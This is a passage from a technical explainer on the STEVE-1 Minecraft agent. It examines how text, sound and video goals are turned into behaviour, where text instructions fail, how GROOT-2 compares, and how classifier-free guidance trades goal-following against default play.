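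The conclusion holds for the prior, which converted the vectors of "get dirt" and "dig as far as possible" into useful goals without any example that used those words. Even a prior that had learned little more than a constant shift could probably do the same. The filter also applied only to words, so a clip of a player breaking the ground could have stayed in the data if it was paired with a sentence about mining or making a hole.

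MineCLIP had already learned what "dirt" looks like from narrated videos, and the policy had learned to dig from players who dig constantly, so the experiment doesn't show that STEVE-1 can follow an instruction about something new to the whole system. Lifshitz and colleagues credit MineCLIP with most of the language understanding.

Gideoni and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on models that describe images. They joined a separately trained image model and language model using image-text pairs from which they had removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Both models had already learned these concepts. The largest combined model, with 7 billion parameters, named the missing concept in 21.5% of pictures that showed it, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full set of pairs. For a small model that picks a matching text for an image, the figures were 3.8% and 81.0%.

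The contrast suggests that STEVE-1 succeeds with "dirt" because MineCLIP had already connected the word with what dirt looks like. Gideoni and colleagues' models had to learn that connection from the pairs, and they mostly failed when the pairs were missing. A comparable test for STEVE-1 would also remove "dirt" and "dig" from the narration used to train MineCLIP. If the agent could then no longer dig when asked, that would show that how well the prior generalises depends on MineCLIP having seen the concept with its name.

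### Goals from sound

The policy accepts any vector that resembles a video clip's embedding, so other kinds of input can be turned into goals the same way. *STEVE-Audio* (Lenzen, Raut and Melnik, 2024) added sound without retraining the policy. If a user plays the agent a recording of someone digging, the agent should dig.

MineCLIP has no audio encoder, so a separate model was first trained to match Minecraft sounds with video. It combines MineCLIP's video encoder with an existing sound-classification network. Both were left unchanged, and a further network was trained on top of each to map its output into a new shared space. The training data were about 25 hours of web gameplay without music or commentary, cut into one-second samples. A new prior, built like STEVE-1's but with 256 units per layer, then converts a sound's vector into a MineCLIP video-clip vector. The sounds needed no written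 labels because the videos already included them.

Lenzen and colleagues compared sounds, sentences and clips as goals on six collecting tasks. Each test used 10 worlds and two minutes of play. The table gives the amount collected with a sound as a multiple of the amount collected with a sentence or a clip.

| Item | Sound compared with text | Sound compared with a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | 17.7 | 5.1 |
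| Dirt | 8 | 7.25 |
| Leaves | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Seeds | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Logs | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Cobblestone | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Sound worked better than text on five tasks and better than video clips on four. Lenzen and colleagues suggest that sound is more closely related to video than narration is, since narration includes remarks such as "please like this video". Recordings of the same activity also sound similar, whereas clips of it can differ in many irrelevant details.

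That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favoured sound. With web gameplay alone, the sound-guided agent performed poorly. It improved significantly after Lenzen and colleagues added two hours of video chosen to suit the test tasks. They added nothing similar for text or clips, and they put little effort into choosing good prompts. The clip for wood seems to have been particularly badly chosen. Judging by the ratios, the agent collected about 3.6 times as many logs with a sentence as with that clip, although clips often worked better than text in Lifshitz and colleagues' tests. The large multiples may therefore partly reflect weak sentences and clips.

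Sound did much worse on three tasks that required the agent to place a block. Placing dirt sounds very much like digging it, and placing cobblestone sounds like placing anything else made of stone. A better prior wouldn't solve this, because the recording doesn't contain enough information to tell which task the user wants.

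## Where text fails to reach the right goal

A typed instruction goes through four stages before STEVE-1 presses a key. MineCLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the prior turns that vector into a goal embedding. The goal embedding then has to distinguish the right task from everything else a clip vector can express, and the policy has to act on it. If a user asks for sand and the agent digs up dirt, any of the four stages could be at fault, and a better prior won't help if the policy failed.

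| Stage | What goes wrong | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Sentences with different meanings have nearly the same vector | Change one word, such as "cow" to "sheep", and check which clips each sentence ranks highest |
| Prior | The sentence ranks the right clips first, but the goal embedding lies closer to other clips | Compare the prior's output with clips of the requested task and of similar tasks |
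| Goal space | Clips of two tasks have nearly the same vector, or no clip can show what the user wants | Train a simple classifier to tell the two tasks apart from clip vectors alone |
| Policy | The goal embedding is distinctive, but the agent does something else | Give the agent a clip that the classifier gets right, with the target close by and in view |

A quicker test is to replace the text goal with a visual goal, the embedding of a video clip, and keep the policy fixed. This bypasses both the text encoder and the prior, which is why Lifshitz and colleagues used visual goals to measure how the policy improves with more training. If the agent succeeds with the clip and fails with the sentence, the problem is in the text encoder or the prior, though the test doesn't show which. If it fails with both, the problem is probably in the goal space or the policy, unless the clip was a bad one.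 Another test is to reword the instruction. This changes neither the goal space nor the policy, so if one phrase works and its synonym doesn't, the problem is in the text encoder or the prior.

Nobody appears to have run all of these tests on STEVE-1, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other purposes.

### One request in several wordings

Lifshitz and colleagues counted the dirt STEVE-1 collected in 10 episodes under each of five instructions. The long version of "get dirt" was "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt".

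| Instruction | Dirt blocks collected (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| The long version | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

The agent collected 2.9 times as much dirt with the long instruction as with "get dirt", although the paper's text gives the factor as 2. The intervals for the two instructions are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With similar long instructions, the agent collected 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds. The researchers took their short instructions from earlier work or used the first one they tried. They wrote the long ones by stringing together terms related to the task, as people do when writing prompts for image generators.

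Every row used the same policy, so the policy was capable of collecting 26.7 blocks. With the instruction "get dirt", the text encoder and the prior together reduced that by about two thirds.

#### Why piling up synonyms might help

One hypothesis is that the extra phrases cancel out each other's peculiarities. Write the vector of phrase $i$ as $e_i = m + \varepsilon_i$, where $m$ is what all the phrases share (digging up dirt) and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is particular to that phrase. "Get", for instance, turns up in all sorts of sentences that have nothing to do with digging. If the text encoder roughly adds phrases together, the shared parts add up in full, while the particular parts point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose they are at right angles to $m$ and to one another, and each is $\sigma$ times as long as $m$. The cosine similarity between a string of $n$ phrases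 and the shared meaning is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, one phrase has a similarity of 0.71 and five phrases together have 0.91, so the longer string would give the prior a vector closer to the intended clips.

There is some evidence that text encoders combine words roughly by adding their vectors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared the vector for a pair of words, such as "bird" and "swamp", with the sum of their separate vectors, for 5,000 pairs. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, and the text encoders of vision-language models came close to that. But the experiment used pairs of nouns and did not test strings of near-synonyms or MineCLIP.

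Other explanations are possible. MineCLIP was trained on 16-second video snippets paired with the words spoken over them, so a dozen-word instruction may resemble its training text more than a two-word one does. The long instruction also adds content, since "a ton of" specifies a larger amount and "dig" specifies the method. Repeating "get dirt" five times would test the effect of length, and averaging the vectors of the five separate phrases would test the cancelling explanation.

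#### "Kill" works and "hunt" doesn't

Synonyms can also differ completely in their effect. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried three verbs before comparing STEVE-1 with their own agent. These are the success rates:

| Instruction | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill a …" | 6% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| "hunt a …" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
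| "combat a …" | 0% | 6% | 4% | 7% |

STEVE-1 was built for a different Minecraft simulator, so Jiang and Lu wrote an adapter to translate its actions. The adapter may have lowered all of these figures, but it was the same for every verb, so it doesn't explain why "hunt" scored zero with all four animals. That failure must come from the text encoder or the prior.

Even the instruction to "kill" an animal seldom worked in Jiang and Lu's hunting tests, where the agent had to pick the right animal out of four kinds nearby and chase it. Lifshitz and colleagues list "kill" among the instructions STEVE-1 can follow, but only when the agent is already close to the animal and looking at it.

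Their own agent provides evidence about where the animal's identity is lost. It uses a modified MineCLIP to mark where the named target probably is in each frame, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses the marks to steer. After training on the four animals in the table, the agent killed the right animal in 48% of episodes with four new animals, including llamas and horses, and 93% of its kills in those episodes were the right kind. MineCLIP makes the marks by comparing the animal's name with small areas of the picture, so both its text encoder and its image features distinguish llamas from horses. If STEVE-1 confuses species, the loss probably happens later, perhaps when MineCLIP condenses 16 whole frames into one vector.

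Jiang and Lu also trained a version of the agent that received MineCLIP's text vector for the target instead of the marks. It succeeded with the new animals in only 12% of episodes, so a policy can fail to use a text vector even when the vector encodes the right name.

#### When the default behaviour wins

On the same four new animals, STEVE-1 killed a llama in 2% of 100 episodes, a horse in 3%, a mushroom cow in 4% and a spider in 73%. Jiang and Lu suspect that STEVE-1 inherited from VPT a strong tendency to kill certain animals regardless of the instruction. Spiders can also attack players, so they come within reach.

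The instruction did make some difference. The agent killed some animal in about 78 episodes when told to kill a spider, but in about 32 when told to kill a llama or a horse, based on dividing the success rates by the share of kills that were correct. So the default behaviour probably explains much of the pattern, but not all of it.

The result for sand is more extreme, and the word "sand" seems to have had little effect beyond making the agent dig. When asked to "collect sand", STEVE-1 collected sand in 11 of 100 episodes and, by the same arithmetic, dirt in about 81, compared with 75 when it was asked for dirt.

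The policy doesn't fully explain this. In Lenzen and colleagues' tests, the same policy collected far more sand when prompted with a sound than with a sentence, and about 3.5 times as much with a video clip as with a sentence. These comparisons don't give the absolute amounts, but they suggest that a goal embedding can specify sand to some extent, and that the text encoder or the prior often fails to produce such an embedding.

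### Word order and negation

An encoder that adds up words has trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on how the words fit together. "Put dirt on the stone" and "put stone on the dirt" contain the same words, so their sums are identical. Winoground tests models on this problem, using two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in different orders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on it.

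The weakness also appears in models that match music to text. *Don't CLAP* (2026) tested four such contrastive models, giving each the correct caption and one with its attributes swapped. All four ranked the two captions at chance, and the swap barely changed the text vector.

The contrastive loss partly explains this, because it only compares the sentences in a batch. If one sentence is about dirt and the rest are about sheep, boats and furnaces, the word "dirt" is enough to pick the right one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that batches rarely contain a near-copy of a sentence with the words rearranged, so training hardly penalises a model for ignoring word order.

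Models handle negation poorly for a similar reason. People seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't show, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts negation at no more than 0.7% of pretraining captions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) asked models to choose the right description of an image from several options. When the right answer was a negated sentence, CLIP-like models often scored well below chance. They often chose sentences denying the presence of an object that was in the picture, apparently because the object's name matched and the "not" had little effect.

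*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes the problem to using a single vector for the whole sentence, and reports that larger models have it too. However, *Know "No" Better* (2025) shows that further training on sentences with negation can improve CLIP's text encoder. Existing image generators followed negated prompts better when the retrained encoder replaced the original. Since the rest of each generator stayed the same, part of the fault must have been in the original text encoder. The same swap would be a good test for STEVE-1.

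None of these experiments used MineCLIP. It probably shares CLIP's weaknesses because it is descended from CLIP, though the spoken narration it was trained on may contain more negation than captions do. If it does share them, the automatic search for the prior's training pairs would add to the problem, because it could pair "don't chop the tree" with five clips of chopping and train the prior to produce the goal the user ruled out.

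### Requests that a clip can't show

Even with a perfect text encoder, the agent could not follow many instructions, because each goal has to be the embedding of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, of gameplay.

| Instruction | How a successful episode might end | What the clip leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't break the flower" | Almost any way | That breaking the flower was forbidden |
| "Collect three logs" | Picking up a log | The first two logs, apart from a small digit on the screen |
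| "Chop a tree, then dig" | Digging | The tree |
| "Walk until you see water, then stop" | Standing near water | Why the player stopped |
| "Cross the field without harming the sheep" | Standing on the far side | What happened to the sheep |

In the last row, successful episodes can end in the same clips with or without the condition about the sheep. As in the earlier example of going through a cave and then swimming, even a perfect prior would give the policy the same goals for both requests, so the agent would play the same way. More labels for the prior or a better language model in front of it wouldn't change this.

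Some of these requests are easy to handle outside the agent. A user can supply the order by giving one goal after another. Lifshitz and colleagues did this with video clips, asking first for dirt and then for a tower, and the agent built towers, which it almost never did when asked for one directly. A program that reads the inventory could also withdraw the goal after the third log. Sparing the sheep is harder, because the harm occurs while the agent is pursuing a goal that does not rule it out. A program would have to foresee the harm and change the goal in time.

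The goal space can also poorly capture details that are visible in a clip. Jiang and Lu compared MineCLIP's similarity score with the agent's distance from the animal it was hunting. The rank correlation was between −0.37 and −0.59 for the four animals, compared with −0.70 to −0.84 for a score based on how large and central the animal was on the screen. Agents trained on MineCLIP's score tended to stand and look at the target from a distance. For the instruction "dig a hole", the agent dug out one block, then stood beside the hole and looked at it. These experiments didn't use the score as a goal embedding, but it is computed from the same vectors, and a policy can't learn to approach an animal from a goal that barely changes with distance.

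### What the prior doesn't know

The prior doesn't take the agent's screen as input, so it samples a goal embedding $z$ for the instruction $y$ from $p(z \mid y)$. It would be more useful to sample from $p(z \mid y, h)$, where $h$ is what the agent has seen so far. Suppose 80% of the clips that fit "get wood" show oaks and 20% show birches. In a birch forest, the prior still produces an oak goal 80% of the time. The policy follows goals loosely, so it may chop a birch anyway, but only by luck. Similarly, an agent carrying dirt and told to build a tower may receive a goal that shows a tower of logs.

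For now, the user has to choose instructions that fit the scene. The tasks that Lifshitz and colleagues list as achievable have preconditions. The prompt "Craft a wooden pickaxe, make a wooden pickaxe" works if the agent has the materials and is already looking at a crafting table, and requests for flowers work best where flowers grow.

One suggested fix is to give the prior the agent's observations as well as the text. The data for this already exist, because every labelled clip comes from a longer recording that includes the frames before it. But the prior would then have to learn how scenes and sentences combine, and 2,000 hand-labelled clips may be too few for that.

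Converting text vectors into visual ones is hard even with the scene as an input. Besides the mismatched similarities described in the previous section, Gideoni and colleagues examined analogies. They prove that a linear map can carry every concept from one space to another only if all sums that hold in the first also hold in the second. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in text, the same must hold for the image vectors. They tested 15,455 analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. Therefore, no linear map can convert all the concepts correctly.

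STEVE-1's prior is a small nonlinear network, so the proof doesn't rule out a good conversion. The proof does mean that the prior has to learn exceptions from examples, which are scarce for rare requests. The result may also overstate the difficulty for Minecraft, because some of the analogies involve countries and capital cities, which are hard to recognise in a picture and irrelevant to tasks such as digging.

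### Are clips better instructions than sentences?

Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 often did better with visual goals than with text goals. They suggest that the prior may miss some of a sentence's meaning, and that a clip shows the behaviour more precisely than a few words describe it. The prior doesn't take the scene into account, but that can't explain the gap by itself, because the researchers also used each clip unchanged in all 10 test worlds.

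The comparison gave the clips an advantage. A person chose each clip to show the completed task clearly, from candidates that a program had found in a tenth of the gameplay. Most of the text prompts were short first attempts, and the table for dirt shows how much a better prompt can improve the results. The prior also draws at random, so the results for text include unlucky draws. Guidance strength differed slightly as well, at 7 for clips and 6 for text. A fairer test would choose the best of several text prompts, or draw the clips at random from those that fit the task.

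Results from other groups are mixed. Lenzen and colleagues' agent did better with a video clip when the goal was sand, but did better with a sentence for logs. In Seo and Yoon's hunting test, STEVE-1 did about equally badly with clips and sentences.

### GROOT-2: learning from sentences and video together

In *GROOT-2*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested STEVE-1 on 100 Minecraft tasks as a baseline for their own agent. GROOT-2 builds on GROOT, which learns what a reference video means while learning to act. GROOT-2 has no separate prior. Its encoder turns either a video or a sentence into a distribution over goals, and the policy trains on goals of both kinds.

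#### Two ways for a goal to lose its meaning

GROOT's loss adds a cloning term to a divergence term that grows with the information in the goal. Cai and colleagues point out that many goal spaces can have nearly the same total loss. They order them by the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{cloning term}}{\text{cloning term} + \text{divergence term}}.$$

A goal space with a cloning term of 0.2 and a divergence term of 1.8 has the same total, 2.0, as one with those values swapped. But the first has $R = 0.1$ and the second has $R = 0.9$, and they behave very differently.

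When $R$ is near 0, the goal practically lists the actions to take, and the policy makes little use of the screen. This is called mechanical imitation. For example, if a video shows a player walking forward and mining a diamond, an agent that copies the movements in a different cave may walk into lava. When $R$ is near 1, the goal contains almost nothing and the policy doesn't use it, which is known as posterior collapse. A useful goal is between these extremes and represents something like "mine the diamond", but the loss alone doesn't favour it.

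#### The joint training

Labelled examples are meant to settle the choice. For a recording without a sentence, the loss is close to GROOT's, but the divergence term compares the goal only with what the first frame suggests. For a recording with frames $o_{1:N}$, actions $a_{1:N}$ and a sentence $w$, the encoder $e$ takes the goal $z$ from the sentence instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lab}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid w)}\Big[\sum_{t} -\log \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z)\Big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid w)}\big[\log e(z \mid o_{1:N})\big].$$

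The first term trains the policy to play from text goals directly. The second raises the probability that the encoder maps the video to the same goal as its sentence. The goals drawn from text stay fixed in this term, so training moves the encoder's output for the video towards its output for the sentence. The weight $\beta_2$ is 0.1.

This design avoids two of STEVE-1's problems. The policy trains on text goals directly, so they don't have to be converted to resemble clip vectors. The text encoder also outputs a vector for each word instead of one for the whole sentence, which could preserve word order, though Cai and colleagues don't test that.

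This approach needs far more labels than STEVE-1. About 35% of its Minecraft data had a sentence attached, compared with the 0.06% of gameplay that people labelled for STEVE-1. The labels were based on the event log of OpenAI's contractor recordings. ChatGPT wrote a description for each of 1,518 kinds of event, such as mining cobblestone, and the researchers attached it to the 112 frames before each event and the 16 after. This produced 414,387 labelled segments, or about 53 million frames. The main text gives the full dataset as 160 million frames and the appendix as 1.6 billion. The smaller number fits the roughly 2,000 hours of recordings.

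The researchers tested both parts of the loss by removing each in turn on Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks. Without the loss for labelled data, success with reference videos fell from 76% to 10%. The arm copied the path it had seen and ignored the blocks' colours and shapes. Without the loss for unlabelled data, success with text fell from 82% to 12%. Success with text was 10% when none of the data was labelled, 65% when a quarter was and 82% when half was. Further labels added almost nothing.

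#### The 100 tasks

The Minecraft tasks fall into eight families. Each task had 30 trials, and the table gives average success rates in percent.

| Family (tasks) | VPT, no goal | STEVE-1, text | STEVE-1, video | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, text | GROOT-2, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (16) | 11 ± 3 | 12 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 | 18 ± 5 | 40 ± 7 | 37 ± 4 |
| Hunt (10) | 20 ± 4 | 9 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 | 28 ± 8 | 43 ± 5 | 48 ± 7 |
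| Ride (4) | 7 ± 2 | 54 ± 8 | 38 ± 9 | 26 ± 6 | 46 ± 6 | 51 ± 4 |
| Breed (8) | 2 ± 0 | 4 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 | 22 ± 6 | 20 ± 4 |
| Craft (20) | 4 ± 1 | 5 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 15 ± 4 | 18 ± 3 | 27 ± 3 |
| Mine (20) | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 3 | 10 ± 4 | 22 ± 7 | 37 ± 5 | 36 ± 7 |
| Interact (10) | 21 ± 6 | 53 ± 9 | 40 ± 8 | 57 ± 8 | 55 ± 4 | 63 ± 6 |
| Plant (12) | 22 ± 7 | 33 ± 8 | 43 ± 7 | 75 ± 6 | 75 ± 9 | 77 ± 7 |

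STEVE-1 did better with text than with video at riding (54% to 38%) and at interacting with objects (53% to 40%). Video was ahead in the other six families, most clearly in planting (43% to 33%). Weighting the families by their number of tasks gives about 17% for text and 18% for video, while counting each family equally gives 22% and 21%, so these results don't support the claim that text goals are simply worse.

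The evidence is also too weak to conclude that text is the better way to ask for riding. If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's results for the robot arm, the 16-point gap is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, and it comes from four tasks. The evidence for a gap in planting is even weaker. Both results also depend on the particular sentences and videos, and changing a verb or clip could easily reverse them.

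The hunting result is more robust. STEVE-1 succeeded in 9% of trials with text and 10% with video, while VPT with no goal reached 20%. Cai, Wang and colleagues had also found that STEVE-1 with text did worse than VPT on ROCKET-1's two hunting tasks. Video bypasses the text encoder and the prior, so repairing those would probably not be enough. The goal space may not represent the animal clearly, or the policy may have lost some of its hunting skill during further training on recordings of house building and pickaxe making. Guidance may also suppress the attacks that VPT makes by default, which account for its 20%. Running STEVE-1 on these tasks with no goal would help distinguish these explanations. If it still hunted less than VPT, the further training would be the likely cause.

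GROOT-2 reached 43% at hunting with text and 48% with video. It receives larger images than STEVE-1, so its results can't be credited to the training method alone. GROOT is a closer comparison because both agents learn their own goal space from reference videos. In the hunting tasks, Cai and colleagues saw GROOT repeat the attack action mechanically, while GROOT-2 kept track of the animal. Training with sentences had improved what the agent inferred from a video, even when it was given no text instruction.

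## How hard to push the instruction: guidance against natural behaviour

STEVE-1's policy can behave as if it had no goal even when given a suitable goal embedding. Baker and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the version of VPT trained on captions. When Lifshitz and colleagues saw it in STEVE-1, they used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, to counter it. This exaggerates the difference a goal makes to the agent's choices, by an amount set by the guidance strength, λ. If λ is too low, the agent mostly shows its default behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent starts doing things that neither a player nor the user would choose.

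### How guidance works

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed the technique for diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. Earlier researchers had trained a separate classifier to recognise, say, a malamute in a noisy picture, and nudged each step towards pictures it recognised more confidently. The results were more typical of the class but less varied. This method needs an extra model, and a picture might score well by fooling the classifier instead of looking more like a malamute. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to work both with and without the class label, by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. At each step they compared the network's predictions with and without the label, and moved further in the direction the label had shifted the prediction.

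In STEVE-1, the predictions are about actions. The policy gets no goal in a tenth of training cases, so it also learns what players do in general. During play, it scores every available action twice, once with the goal $z$ and once without, and combines the two sets of scores, known as logits:

$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\,f(h,z) - \lambda\,f(h),$$

where $h$ is the history of frames. A logit is the logarithm of an action's probability, up to a constant that all the actions share. Turning the combined logits back into probabilities therefore gives

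$$p_\lambda(a \mid h,z) \;\propto\; \frac{p(a \mid h,z)^{1+\lambda}}{p(a \mid h)^{\lambda}} \;=\; p(a \mid h)\left[\frac{p(a \mid h,z)}{p(a \mid h)}\right]^{1+\lambda}.$$

By the Bayes identity for relabelled cloning, the ratio in brackets equals $p(z \mid h,a)/p(z \mid h)$, so

$$p_\lambda(a \mid h,z) \;\propto\; p(a \mid h)\left[\frac{p(z \mid h,a)}{p(z \mid h)}\right]^{1+\lambda}.$$

The ratio is above 1 for actions that make the goal clip more likely. At λ = −1, the ratio has no effect and the agent shows its default behaviour. At λ = 0, the agent follows the policy as trained. Above 0, the agent favours actions that point to the goal, and does so more strongly than the recorded players who reached it.

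Guidance can only enlarge a difference that the policy has already learned. If two actions have the same ratio, guidance leaves the odds between them unchanged, however large λ is. If every action has a ratio of 1, the goal makes no difference and the agent behaves as it does by default at any λ.

Ho and Salimans call the ratio an implicit classifier because it estimates how strongly an output indicates the label. They warn that imperfect predictions may produce a poor classifier. STEVE-1's two predictions come from the same network, but nothing forces them to be consistent. An action's goal-directed probability, averaged over all the clips that might follow, should equal its default probability. Training achieves this only approximately, and guidance raises the ratio, including any resulting error, to the power of 1 + λ.

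### A worked example

Suppose an agent is running across a field with an animal within reach, and its goal clip shows a player hitting an animal. The agent can keep running, attack, or drop the item in its hand. The top two rows of the table are the policy's predictions, and the other rows are calculated with the formula.

| | Run | Attack | Drop item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour (λ = −1) | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
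| With the goal (λ = 0) | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| λ = 1 | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| λ = 3 | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| λ = 6 | 0.1% | 24% | 76% |

The goal multiplies the probability of running by 0.75, of attacking by 1.98 and of dropping the item by 5. Moderate guidance works as intended, and at λ = 3 the agent attacks 78% of the time, about twice as often as without guidance. But dropping the item has the largest ratio, so raising λ favours it most. At λ = 6, the formula raises the ratios to the seventh power, to about 121 for attacking and 78,125 for dropping. Above a λ of about 4.7, the agent is more likely to drop the item than to attack, although players drop items only once in a thousand steps.

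The figure of 0.5% could easily be a mistake. If dropping items has nothing to do with hitting animals, the right figure is 0.1% with or without the goal, and at λ = 6 the agent should drop its item about 0.004% of the time. An error of 0.4 percentage points raises this to 76%. Training does little to correct such an error, because the error adds only about 0.002 per step to the average loss. Guidance also exaggerates an action if the policy predicts it correctly with the goal but underestimates it without one. This is a risk for rare actions, since only a tenth of the training cases teach the policy to predict without a goal.

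The numbers are invented. STEVE-1 does well with λ at 6 or 7, so errors this damaging can't be common in the situations its tests covered. They are more likely in unfamiliar situations, where the training data contains few examples of what players do.

The simplest protection would be to rule out any action to which the policy gives a very low probability even with the goal. With a cut-off of 1%, the agent would attack 99.6% of the time at λ = 6. But many useful key presses are rare. Opening the inventory takes one press, which might have a 0.1% chance at each step without the goal. If the goal raises this to 2%, guidance at λ = 1 raises it to 29%, and at 20 steps a second the agent opens the inventory almost at once instead of after a few seconds. The 1% cut-off would allow this press, but it would block a press that the goal raised only to 0.5%.

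#### Guidance, temperature and wording

Users of generative models often adjust the sampling temperature $T$, which divides the logits and so raises each probability to the power of $1/T$. A low temperature makes likely actions more likely, regardless of why they are likely. In the example, running is still the most likely action when the agent is given the goal, so lowering the temperature would make the agent less likely to follow the instruction. At a temperature of 1/7, which gives the same exponent as λ = 6, the agent runs 95% of the time and attacks 5% of the time.

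Guidance and low temperature both make the results less varied. Ho and Salimans present guidance as a way to get this effect in diffusion models, where lowering the temperature directly had produced blurry pictures.

Rewording the instruction changes the goal embedding $z$ and with it all the ratios, whereas λ sets the power to which the formula raises them. Unlike raising λ, a better wording can therefore correct a wrong ratio.

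#### A substitute for repeated training

Relabelled cloning produces a policy that improves only slightly on the players, and guidance also makes up for this. In the earlier lava example, the policy took the risky way to the diamond only 56% of the time, even though it works more often than the safe way (50% against 40%). Guidance at λ = 6 raises this to 83%, because the odds of taking the risky way rise from 1.25 to 1.25<sup>7</sup>. For a single decision like this, guidance at λ = 9 gives exactly the same policy as ten rounds of training the policy on its own successes.

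The two methods differ when the agent makes a series of decisions. Repeated training measures how often the goal follows when the improved policy also makes the later choices, while the ratio in the guidance formula still assumes that an ordinary player takes over after the next key press.

Guidance can also worsen outcomes that the goal doesn't mention, such as deaths. At λ = 6, the policy gets the diamond more often than it does without guidance, but it also dies more often. For a user who thinks a death cancels out a diamond, the average score falls from 0.18 without guidance to 0.07.

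### What happened when STEVE-1's λ varied

Lifshitz and colleagues varied λ and recorded what the agent collected and how far it travelled. The amounts of wood and dirt rose until λ reached about 5 to 7, then declined. With λ tuned for each measure, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as at λ = 0, and travelled 1.7 times as far. They call this an improvement of "orders of magnitude", which is too strong for dirt and distance. Guidance still had a much larger effect on the amounts collected than longer instructions, which raised them by factors of 1.6 to 3.3.

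Wood collection probably benefits so much because chopping is easy to interrupt. Suppose an agent at a trunk attacks on 90% of steps by default and 95% with the goal. One log takes 60 attacks in a row. If the agent drew each action independently, it would complete them only 5% of the time, even with the goal. At λ = 6, the probability of attacking rises to 99.94% per step, and the agent completes the sequence 96% of the time. A small change in each step's probability can therefore decide whether the agent gets any wood. The real policy also sees its recent frames, so its actions aren't independent, but the same reasoning applies to any task that needs persistence. Travelling needs less help because running around is already close to VPT's default behaviour.

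With guidance and a suitable sentence, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as the VPT baseline, the early-game model with no goal. Dividing by the 15-fold gain from guidance suggests that, without guidance, STEVE-1 would collect only about a third as much wood as VPT, even when told to chop trees. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons may not have used the same goals, but the trained policy seems to follow instructions only weakly without guidance.

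The decline above λ = 7 is what one would expect if guidance magnifies errors about rare actions, but the researchers don't describe what the agent did wrong at those settings, so other explanations are possible. They also chose λ using the same kinds of measurement they then reported, which may slightly inflate the results.

#### Training without dropping the goal

To test whether dropping the goal during training helped, Lifshitz and colleagues trained a second policy that always received a goal. Both policies were trained on 100 million frames, with 15 to 50 steps between goals, and tested with video clips as goals. The second policy can't use guidance because it never learned to predict actions without a goal.

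With no guidance, the policy that always had a goal in training did only slightly better on a few measures. At λ = 3, the policy trained with dropped goals collected two to three times as many items as the policy that always had one. All versions travelled about equally far. The gain is smaller than in the sweep, but the two aren't directly comparable because these policies had shorter gaps between goals, less training and a lower λ.

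The original VPT could instead have supplied the prediction without a goal. That would leave all of STEVE-1's training for goals, but it would double the number of models in memory. It would also distort the ratio, because STEVE-1 was trained further on gameplay of people building houses and making pickaxes. STEVE-1 therefore differs from VPT in ways unrelated to the current goal, and guidance would exaggerate those differences too.

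### Three kinds of natural behaviour

Lifshitz and colleagues describe λ as a knob that trades goal-directed behaviour against default behaviour. To know what the agent gives up when the user raises λ, we need to know what was good about the default behaviour. It could be natural in that people play that way, that the movements are smooth, or that the agent sensibly handles everything the instruction doesn't mention.

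**Likely under human play.** A perfectly trained policy at λ = 0 chooses each action as often as the players who went on to produce the goal clip. Any other setting departs from those frequencies. In the worked example at λ = 6, the agent spends three quarters of its steps on an action that players take once in a thousand steps. One could measure the departure by averaging the log-probability that VPT assigns to the agent's actions at several values of λ. This would miss behaviour that looks odd only over a longer time, such as walking in circles, so players should also watch recordings and guess which show a person.

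An agent's behaviour can be jerky even if each movement is common in the recordings, because the agent can swing the view left and right from one step to the next. Smooth behaviour also isn't the same as humanlike behaviour. People hesitate and overshoot, and an agent that copied them perfectly would too.

An agent should handle what the instruction leaves unsaid. Someone who asks for wood expects the agent to look for a tree if it can't see one, walk around lava on the way and defend itself against a spider. VPT does some of this by default because it learned from players who do. One could measure this ability by starting the agent far from the nearest tree, or putting a hazard in its path, and counting successful searches and deaths at each value of λ.

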